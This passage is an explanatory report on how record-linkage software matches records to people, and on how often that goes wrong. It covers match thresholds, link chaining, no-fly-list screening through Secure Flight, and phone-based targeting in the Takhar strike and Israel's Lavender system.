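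The proof limits the false positive rate for pairs. Because it doesn't depend on the prior odds, it doesn't limit the false discovery rate, the share of reported matches that are wrong, which can be high even when the false positive rate is tiny. In the airline example, a limit of one false match per billion pairs would still allow about 100 false matches per million passengers.

In 1968, Benjamin Tepping proposed a method for setting the thresholds by expected loss, which Binette and Steorts describe. For each pair, the organisation calculates the expected loss from linking, rejecting or reviewing it, and chooses the option with the lowest. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for a review, 10 for a missed match and 100 for a false match. If the probability of a true match is *p*, the expected loss is 100(1 − *p*) for linking and 10*p* for rejecting. Linking is best when *p* is above 99 percent, rejecting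 is best when it is below 10 percent, and review is best in between.

Now suppose that missing a listed passenger is as bad as 10,000 reviews. Rejecting a pair is then better than reviewing it only when *p* is below 1 in 10,000, so the passenger with a 4 percent chance goes to review. This can be a sensible choice for the airline even though the passenger is almost certainly not the listed person. It assumes that the airline includes the passenger's delay when judging how bad a review is. The US government faces the same trade-off in Secure Flight, its programme for checking airline passengers against the watchlist.

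Review helps only if the reviewer has more information than the program. When two records already agree on name and date of birth, looking at them again won't show whether they belong to one person. The reviewer needs another identifier, a photograph or an answer from the passenger. Fellegi and Sunter also pointed out that manual work is expensive, and that a linkage process is of doubtful use if it sends a large share of its pairs to review.

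Many users accept the threshold that comes with their software. For example, the developers of fastLink, a widely used program, suggest accepting pairs with a match probability above 0.85, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage of Two Gun Violence Data Sets* (2025). If the probabilities are correct, a pair that barely passes has a 15 percent chance of being wrong. That risk may be acceptable for a statistical study, but not for a decision about one of the people in it.

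Default settings also differ widely between programs. In *FlexRL*, Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026) ran seven linkage programs on the same simulated data, using each program's default rule. The two files held 250 and 300 records, 200 people appeared in both, and the programs had four fields to compare. In each file, 2 percent of values were wrong and 0.5 percent were missing, and one field could change over time, as an address does. The table shows averages over ten runs.

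| Program | True links found | Reported links that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| diyar | 17% | 8% |
| BRL | 40% | 13% |
| multilink | 40% | 15% |
| FlexRL | 57% | 18% |
| fastLink | 51% | 30% |
| reclin2 | 57% | 37% |
| Exact agreement on every field | 59% | 41% |
| fedmatch | 61% | 51% |

Much of this is the usual trade-off, in which a stricter rule produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. But FlexRL found the same share of true links as reclin2, with about half the proportion of errors in its results. FlexRL allows for fields that change over time, whereas the other programs count a change as a disagreement. The comparison favours FlexRL because Robach and colleagues developed it and simulated the data in a way that fits its model. Exact matching did badly because many individuals shared all four values.

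### Estimating the probabilities without known matches

An organisation usually has no list of true matches from which to calculate *m* and *u*. Fellegi and Sunter offered two ways to estimate them. One uses outside information about how common each name is and how often clerks make mistakes. The other needs at least three fields whose agreements are independent. The program counts how often each field agrees, how often both fields in each pair agree and how often all three agree. These seven counts give seven equations, which the program can solve for three values of *m*, three values of *u* and the number of true matches.

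Current software mostly uses a method called expectation maximisation. Splink's demonstration, which looks for duplicates among 1,000 fictitious records, shows how it works:

1. The user writes a few strict rules, such as "same first name and date of birth", and guesses what share of true matches they catch. With a guess of 70 percent, Splink estimates that 1 in 336 of the 499,500 possible pairs is a true match.
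2. Splink draws pairs at random to estimate *u*. Nearly all of them are different people, so the share that agree on a field is close to its *u*.
3. To estimate *m*, Splink takes all pairs with the same full name. It starts with rough values of *m* for the other fields and calculates how likely each pair is to be a true match.
4. It then recalculates each *m* as the share of pairs that agree, giving more weight to the likelier matches. It repeats these two calculations until the values settle, which takes 12 rounds in the demonstration.
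5. Every pair in that run has the same name, so the run can't give a value of *m* for names. Splink gets this from a second run on pairs with the same date of birth.

This method finds pairs that look alike. If many of them are relatives or namesakes, the estimates of *m* will partly describe those people instead of true matches. A watchlist is particularly hard because it gives the program very few true matches to learn from. Fellegi and Sunter warned that estimates from small files can be quite inaccurate. They thought a sample of pairs whose true status was known could be a useful check.

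Estimates from one set of files also apply to another only if the people are similar and the records were made in the same way. The same problem can arise within a file if one group's records contain more errors than another's, as in the Hamburg school study. A program that uses one average *m* for everyone treats a disagreement as equally strong evidence against a match in both groups, so it misses more true matches in the group with more errors.

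### When fields are not independent

Adding up the points is correct only if agreement on one field doesn't change the chance of agreement on another, both among pairs of records for the same person and among pairs for different people. Given name and sex, for example, don't meet this condition. In Asher and colleagues' example of two women called Mary, the shared name already makes agreement on sex likely, so that agreement is almost no further evidence of a match, but the model still adds a point for it.

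This mistake only doubles the odds, but others are much bigger. Suppose a program compares surname and address. With the *m* and *u* in the first table, agreement on surname multiplies the odds by 950. But different people at the same address are often relatives, and perhaps half of all such pairs share a surname. For those pairs, *u* is 0.5, so agreement on surname should multiply the odds by only 1.9. The program overstates this evidence by a factor of 500, which makes it likely to merge a father and son who have the same given name.

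The watchlist example has a similar flaw, because namesakes tend to be close in age. If namesakes are twice as likely as other strangers to share a birth year, the chance of a true match falls from 4 percent to 2 percent.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that this would matter little if the records contained enough identifying detail. Research that Binette and Steorts summarise supports them. Allowing for dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields separated people poorly, but made little difference when they separated people well. *CVPL* (2026), a paper about whether outsiders can link privacy-protected data back to the original records, describes a case where the Fellegi-Sunter model failed badly. The privacy protection had deliberately kept the correlations between fields. The model linked 93 percent of the records, but only 13 percent of its links were correct.

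Statisticians can add terms to the model for fields that tend to agree together. Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, did this for a county health department's patient registry. They plotted the correlations that the simpler model left unexplained, added terms for the largest, and got a model that fitted the data better. A program can also score strongly related fields as one item, such as "same surname and address", with its own *m* and *u*.

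### How one false link merges many people

The Fellegi-Sunter model evaluates each pair of records separately, so it can produce contradictory links, such as one birth linked to two different marriages. When each record can have only one match, a program can prevent this by choosing the set of links with the highest total score. A file with several records per person needs a different step that groups the records by person.

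The standard way to group matched records is to chain the links. If record A matches B and B matches C, the program puts all three in one group, even if it has never compared A with C. This can recover a true match that blocking missed, but it also spreads errors. If one false link joins two groups of 50 records each, it creates 2,500 false pairs.

Records with few details are especially likely to cause such a link. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Walmart, gives the example of a restaurant called Sakura Sushi. One record has an address and phone number in Portland, another has different ones in Seattle, and a third has only the name. The matching program scores the name-only record at 0.91 against the Portland record and 0.88 against the Seattle one, because it contains nothing that conflicts with either. Chaining these matches then merges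 the two restaurants. A hospital record with only the name Maria Rodriguez could merge two patients in the same way.

In the Fellegi-Sunter model, missing fields add no points, so a record with only a name should score too low to link to anything. Programs that learn from examples don't necessarily give such records low scores. Pavani and colleagues say that their training examples contained too few sparse records, so a single threshold for all pairs accepted too many pairs with sparse records.

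Chaining links into groups can produce mostly wrong pairs even when most of the links are right. In *TransClean*, De Meer Pardo, Braschler and colleagues (2025) tested two matching programs on about 174,000 synthetic company records, held out from a set of 868,000 from five sources. One program was DistilBERT, a small language model trained to compare records, and the other was CLER, a larger system designed for matching. About 14 percent of DistilBERT's links were wrong before chaining, but 99.98 percent of the pairs in its groups were wrong afterwards. CLER started with about 2 percent wrong links and ended with 12.5 percent wrong pairs, but chaining also raised the share of true pairs it found from 78 to 87 percent. Checking only the original links would not have shown that DistilBERT's groups were unusable.

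Pavani and colleagues measured the same effect on six public data sets. They compared chaining with a cautious method that adds each record to the group of its best match, and with a method that re-checks every merge. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a system finds most of the true pairs and reports few false ones.

| Data set | Records | Best match only | Chaining | Re-checked merges |
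|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (citations) | 1,879 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Settlements | 3,054 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar (citations) | 66,879 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz (songs) | 193,750 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV | 5,000,000 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining greatly improved the results for the Cora citations, where the cautious method had missed many true matches, but it ruined the results for the two largest files. Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining is safe when more than 90 percent of the pairs are correct beforehand. However, it worsened their own results for settlements, where 99.4 percent of the pairs had been correct.

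### Vetoes and re-checked merges

Re-checking begins with the cautious method's groups. If a link connects two groups, the program takes up to three typical records from each and compares these records across the two groups, pair by pair. A single poor score stops the merge. In the restaurant example, the program would compare Portland directly with Seattle, and the different phone numbers and addresses would keep them apart. Re-checking had the best score, or tied for it, on four of the six data sets. On the songs, it did worse than not merging groups at all. Only about half the pairs there were correct to begin with, and a program that makes so many mistakes can't reliably check its own merges.

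Pavani and colleagues also added several safeguards to the matching itself and reported the effect of two. One was a higher threshold for pairs with few filled-in fields in common. The other was a *veto*, which rejects a pair outright if a chosen field is filled in on both records and clearly differs. They measured purity, which is high when each group contains records of only one thing. For songs, the higher threshold raised purity from 77.7 to 86.1 percent, and adding vetoes raised it to 89.7. For restaurants, the two safeguards together raised purity from 51.6 to 84.4 percent, mostly because of the vetoes. That gain may depend on the set-up, since the same restaurants were easy to group perfectly in the merging test. On three of the other data sets, adding vetoes slightly lowered purity.

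A veto on birth year would have cleared Sergio Ramirez, the car buyer in the TransUnion case. But it would also reject every true match with a mistake in that field, which is 3 percent of true matches under the illustrative values above. A veto on day and month would reject 4 percent. The Fellegi-Sunter model treats such a disagreement as strong evidence against a match, but lets agreement on other fields outweigh it, while a veto rejects the match whatever the other fields show. A veto therefore suits fields that are rarely wrong and rarely change. Phone numbers may work for restaurants, but people change theirs too often.

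De Meer Pardo and Braschler's method, TransClean, repairs groups after chaining. It runs the matching program on pairs that are in the same group only because of chaining. CLER's 213,000 links implied another 69,000 pairs, and when CLER compared these directly, it rejected 48,500 of them. Many of the groups are therefore probably wrong, which can be seen without knowing which records truly match.

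TransClean starts with the groups that have the most rejections and looks for the few links that hold each one together. A person checks some of these links, and the program learns from the answers. TransClean then cuts links until the remaining groups are consistent, and finally restores any it can without creating new contradictions.

With 10,000 checked pairs, TransClean removed 78 percent of CLER's false pairs and lost only 2 percent of the true ones. For DistilBERT, it removed 96 percent of the false pairs but also 36 percent of the true ones. These results assume perfect checking, because the experiments took the answers from the data sets' own labels. When a language model checked the pairs instead, TransClean usually lost more true matches. In a set of camera listings, it lost 88 percent of the true matches DistilBERT had found.

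Hardly any of these tests involved records of people, as opposed to companies, songs or cameras. The error rates may not carry over to a hospital or a watchlist, where some records belong to twins or to fathers and sons with the same name. Chaining multiplies false pairs in the same way for any kind of record. With patients' files, each false pair could lead a doctor to read one person's allergies or test results as another's.

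## How airline passengers are matched to the no-fly list, and how often it goes wrong

The US government screens airline passengers against two lists taken from its central terrorist watchlist. People on the No Fly List may not board, and people on the Selectee List may board only after a more thorough search. Airlines did the matching themselves until January 2009, when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began to take it over through a program called Secure Flight. TSA had moved all the airlines to the program by November 2010.

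### When airlines did the matching

In August 2004, Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because of a name on a government list. Newspapers reported that a terrorism suspect had used the alias "T. Kennedy". Supervisors recognised the senator and let him board, but he said his office took more than three weeks to get the problem fixed. A passenger called Kennedy whom nobody recognised would have had to show in some other way that he wasn't the suspect.

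Airlines also missed people who were on the list. TSA required them to look for names that were identical or similar to the listed ones, but until April 2008 it didn't specify what counted as similar. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2008), auditors interviewed staff at 14 airlines, which carried about 70 percent of domestic passengers in 2005. Not all of the airlines looked for similar names, and those that did looked for different kinds of variation. A passenger could therefore match the list at one airline but not at another.

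Between 2005 and 2007, TSA recorded several cases of people on the No Fly List boarding international flights because an airline's matching had failed. Similar data for domestic flights were generally unavailable. TSA did little to test the airlines' matching in those years. Of 1,145 watchlist-related inspections in 2007, GAO found that only 61 had records mentioning a test of name matching. In April 2008, TSA required every airline to check a minimum range of name variations until Secure Flight was ready.

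### One passenger's route through Secure Flight

In an invented example, Stephen Clarke, a dentist born on 9 June 1974, books a flight from Denver to Boston. The No Fly List contains a different person, Steven Clark, born on 20 June 1973.

The airline has to ask Clarke for his full name, date of birth and gender. It sends these to TSA about three days before the flight, along with his itinerary and any passport details it has. According to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014), between 2 and 3 percent of the airlines' submissions in fiscal year 2012 lacked at least one of the three required details.

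Secure Flight's software gives each passenger a match score against the records on the lists. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) describes three settings that TSA controls: how much weight each detail carries, which name variations and birth dates count as agreeing, and what score counts as a match. TSA keeps the details of these settings secret.

Suppose the software flags Clarke. It then checks whether he is on a list of people the government has already cleared after a complaint. This check works only if he entered his redress number when booking. Clarke has never complained, so his case goes to an analyst, who can consult other government records, some of them classified. If those records show, for example, that the listed man was born in another country, the analyst can clear Clarke, who will never know that he matched.

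If the analyst can't rule Clarke out, Secure Flight tells the airline not to give him a boarding pass. He finds out when he tries to check in. An airline employee checks his identity document and either sends TSA updated details for another automated comparison or calls Secure Flight. The Secure Flight analyst may ask the FBI's screening center for help. TSA then clears Clarke, marks him for extra screening or confirms that he may not fly.

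The identity document is most useful if the booking was wrong or incomplete. If a travel agent typed 1973 instead of 1974, for example, correcting the year might clear Clarke at once. But if he had the same name and birth date as the listed man, his driving licence wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

At the security checkpoint, an officer compares Clarke's boarding pass with his identity document and his face, to stop anyone else from flying on his pass. The officer may accept a small difference between the names. If the difference is large, a TSA call center verifies his identity, and Secure Flight screens him again if his details differ from those in the booking.

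### The date-of-birth window

Secure Flight counts a passenger's birth date as a match if it falls within a certain range of the listed one. The range is useful because an intelligence agency may know a suspect's age only roughly, or a suspect may have documents with different dates. But a wider range also matches more innocent people who have the same name as a suspect.

The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical person on the list, if 300 innocent passengers a day share that person's name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years.

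| Birth dates that count as agreeing | Share of namesakes who match | Innocent passengers who match |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any date | 100% | 300 a day |
| Up to 5 years earlier or later | 17% | 50 a day |
| Up to 1 year earlier or later | 3.3% | 10 a day |
| The same date only | 0.005% | 5 a year |

Even a range of five years clears most of the namesakes. Narrowing it to one year clears most of the rest, but the check would then miss a listed person whose recorded birth date is wrong by two years. Real namesakes tend to be close in age, so they would match somewhat more often than the table shows.

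A date range also handles some mistakes better than others. Swapping the day and the month moves a date by no more than about eleven months, so the two dates would still match within a one-year range. Typing 1961 instead of 1971 moves the date by ten years, so a program that uses only a range would treat the two dates as belonging to different people. A program that counted differing digits would treat this as a small error, because only one digit changed.

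TSA tested birth dates in 2004 and concluded that using them would reduce false matches, but that result doesn't show how wide a range of birth dates should count as a match. TSA's intelligence office set the range, which is secret. TSA officials told GAO that a wider range would produce an unacceptable number of false matches.

### How many passengers match

TSA reported two error-related rates to its parent department for fiscal years 2012 and 2013, and GAO published them. TSA calculated the rates monthly, and the table gives the lowest and highest monthly rates over the two years.

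| Rate | Lowest and highest result | Minimum standard | Target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Domestic match rate: passengers whom the software flags | 0.07–0.12% | 0.125% | 0.1% or less |
| False positive rate: passengers still wrongly matched at the airport | 0.0015–0.0026% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

If 2 million people fly each day and the match rate is 0.08 percent, the software would flag 1,600 of them, or 1 in 1,250. At a false positive rate of 0.002 percent, 40 innocent passengers, or 1 in 50,000, would still be matched when they reached the airport. The rest of the initial matches, about 39 in every 40, would have been either correct or cleared before then. Across the range of rates in the table, the software would flag 1,400 to 2,400 people a day, and 30 to 52 would be wrongly matched at the airport.

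TSA did far better than its own minimum standard for false positives, but that standard was lenient. It would have allowed 1,200 wrong matches a day, and even the stricter target would have allowed 600.

Forty wrong matches a day would amount to 14,600 a year, but probably involve fewer people, because someone whose name and birth date resemble those of a person on the list is likely to match again on the next flight. If each affected passenger flew ten times a year and matched every time, only 1,460 people would be affected. Even with an average rate of 1 in 50,000, a small group can therefore have trouble almost every time they fly.

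### What the figures suggest about extra data and review

The large drop between the two rates is good evidence that most possible matches can be resolved before they affect a passenger. The drop comes from the list of cleared people, the analysts' research and the identity check, but the published rates don't show how much each contributes. The drop doesn't measure the benefit of collecting birth dates, because the software already uses them in the first comparison and their effect is included in the 0.08 percent.

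The two rates also can't simply be subtracted. The match rate is an estimate for domestic passengers who gave a full name and date of birth. TSA doesn't limit the false positive rate to those passengers, and the airlines' incomplete submissions may make false matches more likely. The initial matches also include people who really are on the list, while the false positive rate is supposed to count only mistakes.

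It is not entirely clear what the false positive rate measures. In the main text of its 2014 report, GAO describes it as the share of passengers who are found at the airport to have been wrongly matched. But TSA's performance data formally defines it as the share whose name is "deemed a match" after the whole process, including the identity check. Read literally, that definition would also count correct matches, so there would be fewer mistakes than the rate suggests.

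A more serious gap is that the rate covers only the No Fly and Selectee lists. In December 2009 a man who was not on the watchlist tried to set off a bomb on a flight to the United States, and TSA responded by screening passengers against more lists. Two of these contain people who fit certain threat criteria, even if nobody suspects them of terrorism. A third, the Expanded Selectee List, contains everyone else the government reasonably suspects of terrorism, as long as it has their full name and full date of birth. Passengers who match any of these lists get extra screening.

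GAO found that TSA had no information on how many people it wrongly matched to the additional lists. TSA planned to collect more data, but in June 2014 it couldn't say when, because it hadn't been authorised to hire the staff. The number of people wrongly matched could be large, since false matches increase with the number of records searched. A wrongly matched passenger might have no way to find out, because a search at the checkpoint could also have been random.

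The false positive rate also leaves out mistakes that nobody discovered. If TSA wrongly concluded that Clarke was the listed man and turned him away, he would count as a correct match unless he later proved otherwise. The published rates are therefore best read as rates of errors that TSA noticed on its two original lists. They are also more than a decade old, and both the lists and the number of passengers have changed since.

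### Why 40 percent and 0.002 percent can both be right

In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a report on the watchlist, which by its latest count held more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans. The board found that about 40 percent of the people first flagged as matches turn out not to be the listed person, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. This is consistent with TSA's rate of 0.002 percent, because the board's figure is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (the false discovery rate), while TSA's is the share of unlisted people who were flagged (the false positive rate).

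An invented example shows how both error rates can be correct. Suppose that 100 of the day's 2 million passengers are still possible matches at the airport, and the screening center finds that 60 of them are people on the list and 40 are not. The center would report that 40 percent of the matches were wrong, while TSA would report a false positive rate of 0.002 percent, because the center divides those 40 people by the 100 possible matches and TSA divides them by all 2 million passengers.

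Secure Flight's false discovery rate can't be calculated from the published figures, because TSA reports the number of correct matches only to its own managers. Given the 40 wrong matches a day, 80 percent of all matches would be wrong if there were also 10 correct ones a day, and 29 percent if there were 100.

The share of wrong matches at the screening center has fallen only a little since 2006, when GAO put it at about half, but matching may have improved more than this suggests. If better software and more careful analysts remove the obvious mistakes, the cases left for the center are the difficult ones, and many of those will be wrong. Suppose the center once received 1,000 possible matches and half were wrong. If it now receives 100 and 40 are wrong, the number of wrong matches has fallen by 92 percent, but their share has fallen only from 50 to 40 percent.

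The center's figures also include people stopped by police and border officials, not just airline passengers, and they leave out cases that nobody reports. The Washington Times (2026) reported that more than half of the 21 police officials GAO asked said their officers don't always call the FBI about a watchlist encounter when they should. If officers mostly skip the call when the person they stopped is obviously somebody else, the true share of wrong matches is higher than the center's records suggest. If they skip it for lack of time, the share might be about right, but the center would miss some encounters with people who are on the watchlist.

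### Listed passengers whom the system misses

Missed matches are much harder to count than false ones, because an innocent passenger who can't get a boarding pass will usually complain, while a listed passenger whom the software fails to flag has no reason to. The best way to measure missed matches is to test the software on records whose correct matches are already known.

Before Secure Flight started, TSA hired a contractor to build such a test. According to GAO, the contractor made an artificial watchlist, with the same types of names as the real lists, and an artificial list of about 12,000 passengers. Nearly 1,500 of the passengers were planted matches. Their names and birth dates differed from the watchlist in ways the contractor considered plausible after studying real watchlist records. The contractor put the data together using name-matching software and a review by analysts and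 linguists.

Secure Flight missed some of the planted passengers, though the exact number is secret. TSA officials said the main reason was the range of birth dates accepted as a match. The contractor had used a wider range than TSA, based on its experts' analysis of a watchlist extract. TSA officials checked the results and found that the software had applied TSA's rules correctly every time. The intelligence office then concluded that the missed passengers did not pose an unacceptable risk and should not have been flagged.

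TSA and the contractor therefore disagreed about what should count as a match. The test showed that the software followed its rules, but that those rules excluded some people whom outside experts would have included. TSA's position is reasonable if birth dates on the real watchlist are usually accurate to within its chosen range. If they aren't, the software could miss a listed person while working as TSA intended. The test couldn't settle this because it used planted errors instead of errors that real suspects had made. GAO did not assess whether TSA's definition of a match was appropriate.

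About one in eight passengers in the test was a planted match. True matches are far rarer on real flights, so the test couldn't show what share of the matches flagged there would be correct.

GAO recommended in 2009 that TSA measure false and missed matches regularly and together, because of the trade-off between them. Five years later, GAO found that TSA still did not regularly measure missed matches for any of its lists. TSA officials said missed matches were difficult to measure in real time.

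TSA did look for missed matches when it was considering a change to the software. It ran recent passenger records through the new version to check that it still found everyone on the high-risk lists whom the old version had found. This is a sensible way to avoid making the system worse, but it can't reveal a listed passenger whom both versions miss. The test also covered only a short period, because TSA must delete unmatched passengers' records within seven days of their trip.

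Sometimes TSA learned about a missed match in another way. When GAO asked for a list of known missed matches from November 2010 to July 2013, TSA took more than six months to compile it. The list was incomplete, and many descriptions were too vague to show whether the system had been at fault. TSA agreed to keep better records and to consider more tests with artificial data.

Titles in passengers' bookings can cause missed matches. TSA also keeps lists of low-risk travellers, who are eligible for quicker screening. In December 2012, TSA staff noted that the software was failing to recognise people on one of these lists because they had booked with titles such as "Senator" or "the Honorable". Strict matching caused this error, whereas loose matching had confused Senator Kennedy with somebody else in 2004. The problem came to light because it affected people who wanted to be recognised and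 could report it. A suspect missed because of a title would have had no reason to do so.

Changing the threshold would not catch a listed person who books under a false name and carries a forged document to match, because the false name is what gets compared with the watchlist. Catching that person depends on the identity check at the airport. In June 2012 a TSA official told Congress that passengers could present at least 2,470 variations of identity document, and that it was very difficult for an officer to know them all well. From May 2012 to July 2013, TSA turned away 1,384 people at this check, including some who didn't look like their photograph and some whose documents appeared forged. TSA would not know how many others had got through under a false identity unless they came to its attention for another reason.

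### An unresolved match at the border

Matching can also fail when officials act before a possible match has been resolved. In April 2022, border officials in Yuma, Arizona, were processing a migrant who was a possible match to the watchlist. The National Targeting Center, which investigates such matches for the border agency, asked the Yuma facility to help decide whether the migrant was the listed person. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, nobody at Yuma answered because a rise in arrivals had left the staff overworked. They processed the migrant for release before the targeting center had finished working with the screening center.

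On 21 April the migrant and some family members checked in at Palm Springs airport in California for a flight to Tampa. During preflight screening, the screening center got more information from TSA and confirmed that the migrant was on the watchlist.

The software found the right person at the border, but officials lacked the information to confirm the match. Changing the threshold would have made no difference. The outcome depended on what happened to a possible match while officials waited. At an airport, the airline must withhold the boarding pass until TSA decides, so an innocent traveller may be delayed. At Yuma, the person was released before the match was confirmed, which put the public at risk. Requiring officials to hold everyone until the screening center replies would prevent cases like this one, but it would also keep innocent people in custody, possibly for a long time when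 staff are busy.

### How much a watchlist record must contain

Many false matches begin with a watchlist record that has too little information. The most direct remedy is to require more identifying details before a person goes on the list.

Analysts at the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center examine each nomination to the terrorist watchlist, and the Terrorist Screening Center then reviews it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. The review has to confirm that the record meets a minimum standard for identifying information, which guards against wrong-person errors. It also has to confirm that the evidence against the person meets a minimum standard, which guards against listing someone who shouldn't be on the watchlist.

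TSA checks airline passengers against only part of the watchlist. Officials told GAO that using records without a first name, surname and date of birth could greatly increase the number of misidentified passengers. The Expanded Selectee List therefore includes only records with a full name and full date of birth.

The argument against making such rules too strict is that the government may have only an incomplete record. Early in an investigation, an intelligence agency may know only a suspect's name and approximate age. If the record can't go on the list until somebody finds an exact date of birth, the suspect can fly in the meantime without extra screening. A strict rule might also tempt officials to guess the date, which would be worse than leaving the field empty because the software would treat the guess as evidence. It could then clear the real suspect and flag a namesake born on the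 guessed date.

How much detail a record needs therefore depends on what will happen to the people who match it. A consular officer interviewing a visa applicant can ask about relatives, past addresses and earlier travel, so even a partial record may be useful. Secure Flight screens huge numbers of people using a few details from their bookings, and it can stop someone from travelling. Keeping partial records in the central database but out of automatic passenger screening is a reasonable compromise, but it means that a suspect about whom the government knows very little can board a plane without the software comparing him with his own record.

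## Linking a phone, account, address or vehicle to the person using it

Unlike a name, a phone number belongs to only one line at a time, so software can find the right number with certainty. The wrong person can still answer. Similarly, a police officer looking for a car's previous owner can read the number plate correctly and stop the man who bought the car. The organisation needs evidence of who has the phone or car at the time it acts.

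### How quickly a link goes out of date

A link between a token and a person is a *stale link* if the token has since changed hands. Suppose 5 percent of phone numbers change hands each year. After three years, 0.95³, or about 86 percent, of links are still right, and 14 percent are stale. Suppose also that people lend their phones 5 percent of the time. The intended person then holds the phone in 0.857 × 0.95, or about 81 percent, of cases, and somebody else holds it in the other 19 percent.

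If *c* is the share of numbers that change hands each year, *t* the age of the link in years and *l* the share of the time that phones are on loan, then

chance that the wrong person holds the phone = 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵗ(1 − *l*).

| Age of the link | Stale | Wrong person holds the phone |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 1 year | 5% | 10% |
| 3 years | 14% | 19% |
| 5 years | 23% | 26% |
| 10 years | 40% | 43% |

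Confirming the owner every month would almost eliminate outdated links, but it would not show whether a phone has been lent to someone else. That requires checking who has the phone at the time.

The lending rate is a guess, but the 5 percent turnover is close to the American figure. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* (Lee and Narayanan, 2021) cites official counts of about 35 million numbers disconnected each year and more than 860 million in use, which is about 4 percent.

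The model also assumes that every number is equally likely to change hands. If half of all numbers never changed hands and the other half did so at 10 percent a year, 33 percent of ten-year-old links would be stale instead of 40 percent. More seriously, people who think they are being tracked have a reason to get rid of their phones, so the links that an army or police force most wants to use may go stale much faster than average.

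### Strikes located by SIM card

The Intercept (2014) reported that the US military and the CIA were locating people for drone strikes and night raids by tracking their phones, often without an informant to confirm who was carrying them. They tracked either the handset or its SIM card, the removable chip that connects a phone to its number.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, support part of this account. They confirm that the NSA equipped drones and other aircraft with devices that imitate a phone mast and make a target's phone connect to them. This let the military locate a phone to within 30 feet, according to The Intercept. One document says the technology helped kill or capture "untold numbers" of enemies in Afghanistan. The Intercept quotes nothing from the documents about how often someone other than the target had the phone.

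The evidence about mistakes came mainly from an anonymous former drone operator who had worked with the NSA on a military task force. He was certain that innocent people had died because of phone tracking, but he gave no count. He said some targets were unaware of the tracking and lent their phones to friends, wives or children. Some Taliban leaders knew about it, and at meetings they put all their SIM cards in a bag, mixed them up and each took one at random. If each man puts in one card, on average only one of them leaves with his own, however many attend.

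The operator said of a tracked phone, "We don't know who's behind it, who's holding it." He estimated that phone location had triggered almost 90 percent of the strikes and raids he worked on in Afghanistan. That figure shows how heavily his unit relied on phones, but it isn't an error rate. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone crew member who spoke under his own name, confirmed that targets changed phones and SIM cards to avoid tracking. He could not confirm how often the intelligence was wrong, because crews like his knew little about where it came from.

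A strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, according to the anonymous operator, but both often relied on NSA data. In Yemen, the military used the phone signal to decide where to look and aerial video as confirmation. The video can show that a man is standing where the phone is, but not that he is the man the military wants, unless somebody recognises him. The two sources can therefore agree even when the phone has changed hands.

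Caitlin Hayden, a spokesperson for the White House's National Security Council, replied that assessments were "not based on a single piece of information". She would not say whether strikes ever went ahead without human sources. The Intercept also cited an estimate that drones had killed at least 273 civilians in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under President Obama. The estimate doesn't separate people mistaken for the target from people who were nearby, so it can't be used to count wrong-person errors.

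### The man killed in Takhar

In September 2010, American forces attacked an election convoy in Takhar province, in northern Afghanistan, and killed Zabet Amanullah. Kate Clark's report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, *The Takhar attack*, describes him as a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. He had moved back to Takhar from Kabul to work on his nephew's election campaign.

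The international force in Afghanistan said it had killed Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban official in the province. US special forces told Clark that they had been tracking phones connected to Amin. They had come to believe that one SIM card had passed to him and that he had then started to call himself Zabet Amanullah. They said the dead man was Amin.

Clark concluded that the two were different people. The real Amin was alive in Pakistan, where an interviewer spoke to him after the strike. The military stood by its identification, which is very hard to reconcile with Amin being alive. Outsiders can't examine the secret intelligence behind that identification.

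The analysts considered that a SIM card might have changed hands but, if Clark is right, they were mistaken about who had received it. The man on the phone gave his name as Zabet Amanullah, and the simplest explanation was that this was his real name. The analysts treated it as an alias, and so counted evidence against their theory as support for it. After that, hardly anything said on the phone could have corrected them.

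Asking a local official in Takhar whether Amanullah existed would have tested the theory that his name was an alias, without relying on the phone. Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* quotes a passage of Clark's report that blames something "catastrophically wrong" in the intelligence. According to the same post, Afghans could not believe that the American military in the area had never heard of Amanullah, whose return had been publicly celebrated.

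### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Ten years after the report on SIM cards, Abraham (2024) reported similar claims about Israel's war in Gaza. *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, said the army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Most of the detail came from six unnamed intelligence officers. A book published under a pen name in 2021 had proposed a machine that would generate thousands of potential targets, and Abraham identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit.

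The officers said that about 10 percent of Lavender's marks were wrong and that the army knew this. Some were listing errors, involving people such as police officers, whose communications resembled a militant's. Others were wrong-person errors, involving people who shared a militant's name and nickname or were using a phone that had once been his. Abraham's sources did not say how many errors were of each kind.

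If 10 percent of 30,000 marks were wrong, 3,000 people would have been marked by mistake. The error rate could also rise between the marking and the attack. One officer said Gazans changed phones constantly during the war, for example by giving them to a friend or a wife. If 5 percent of the correctly linked phones had changed hands by the time of an attack, the error rate would have risen from 10 to 14.5 percent.

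Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which one source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. This check would detect that a phone had passed from a militant to his wife, but not that it had passed to his brother.

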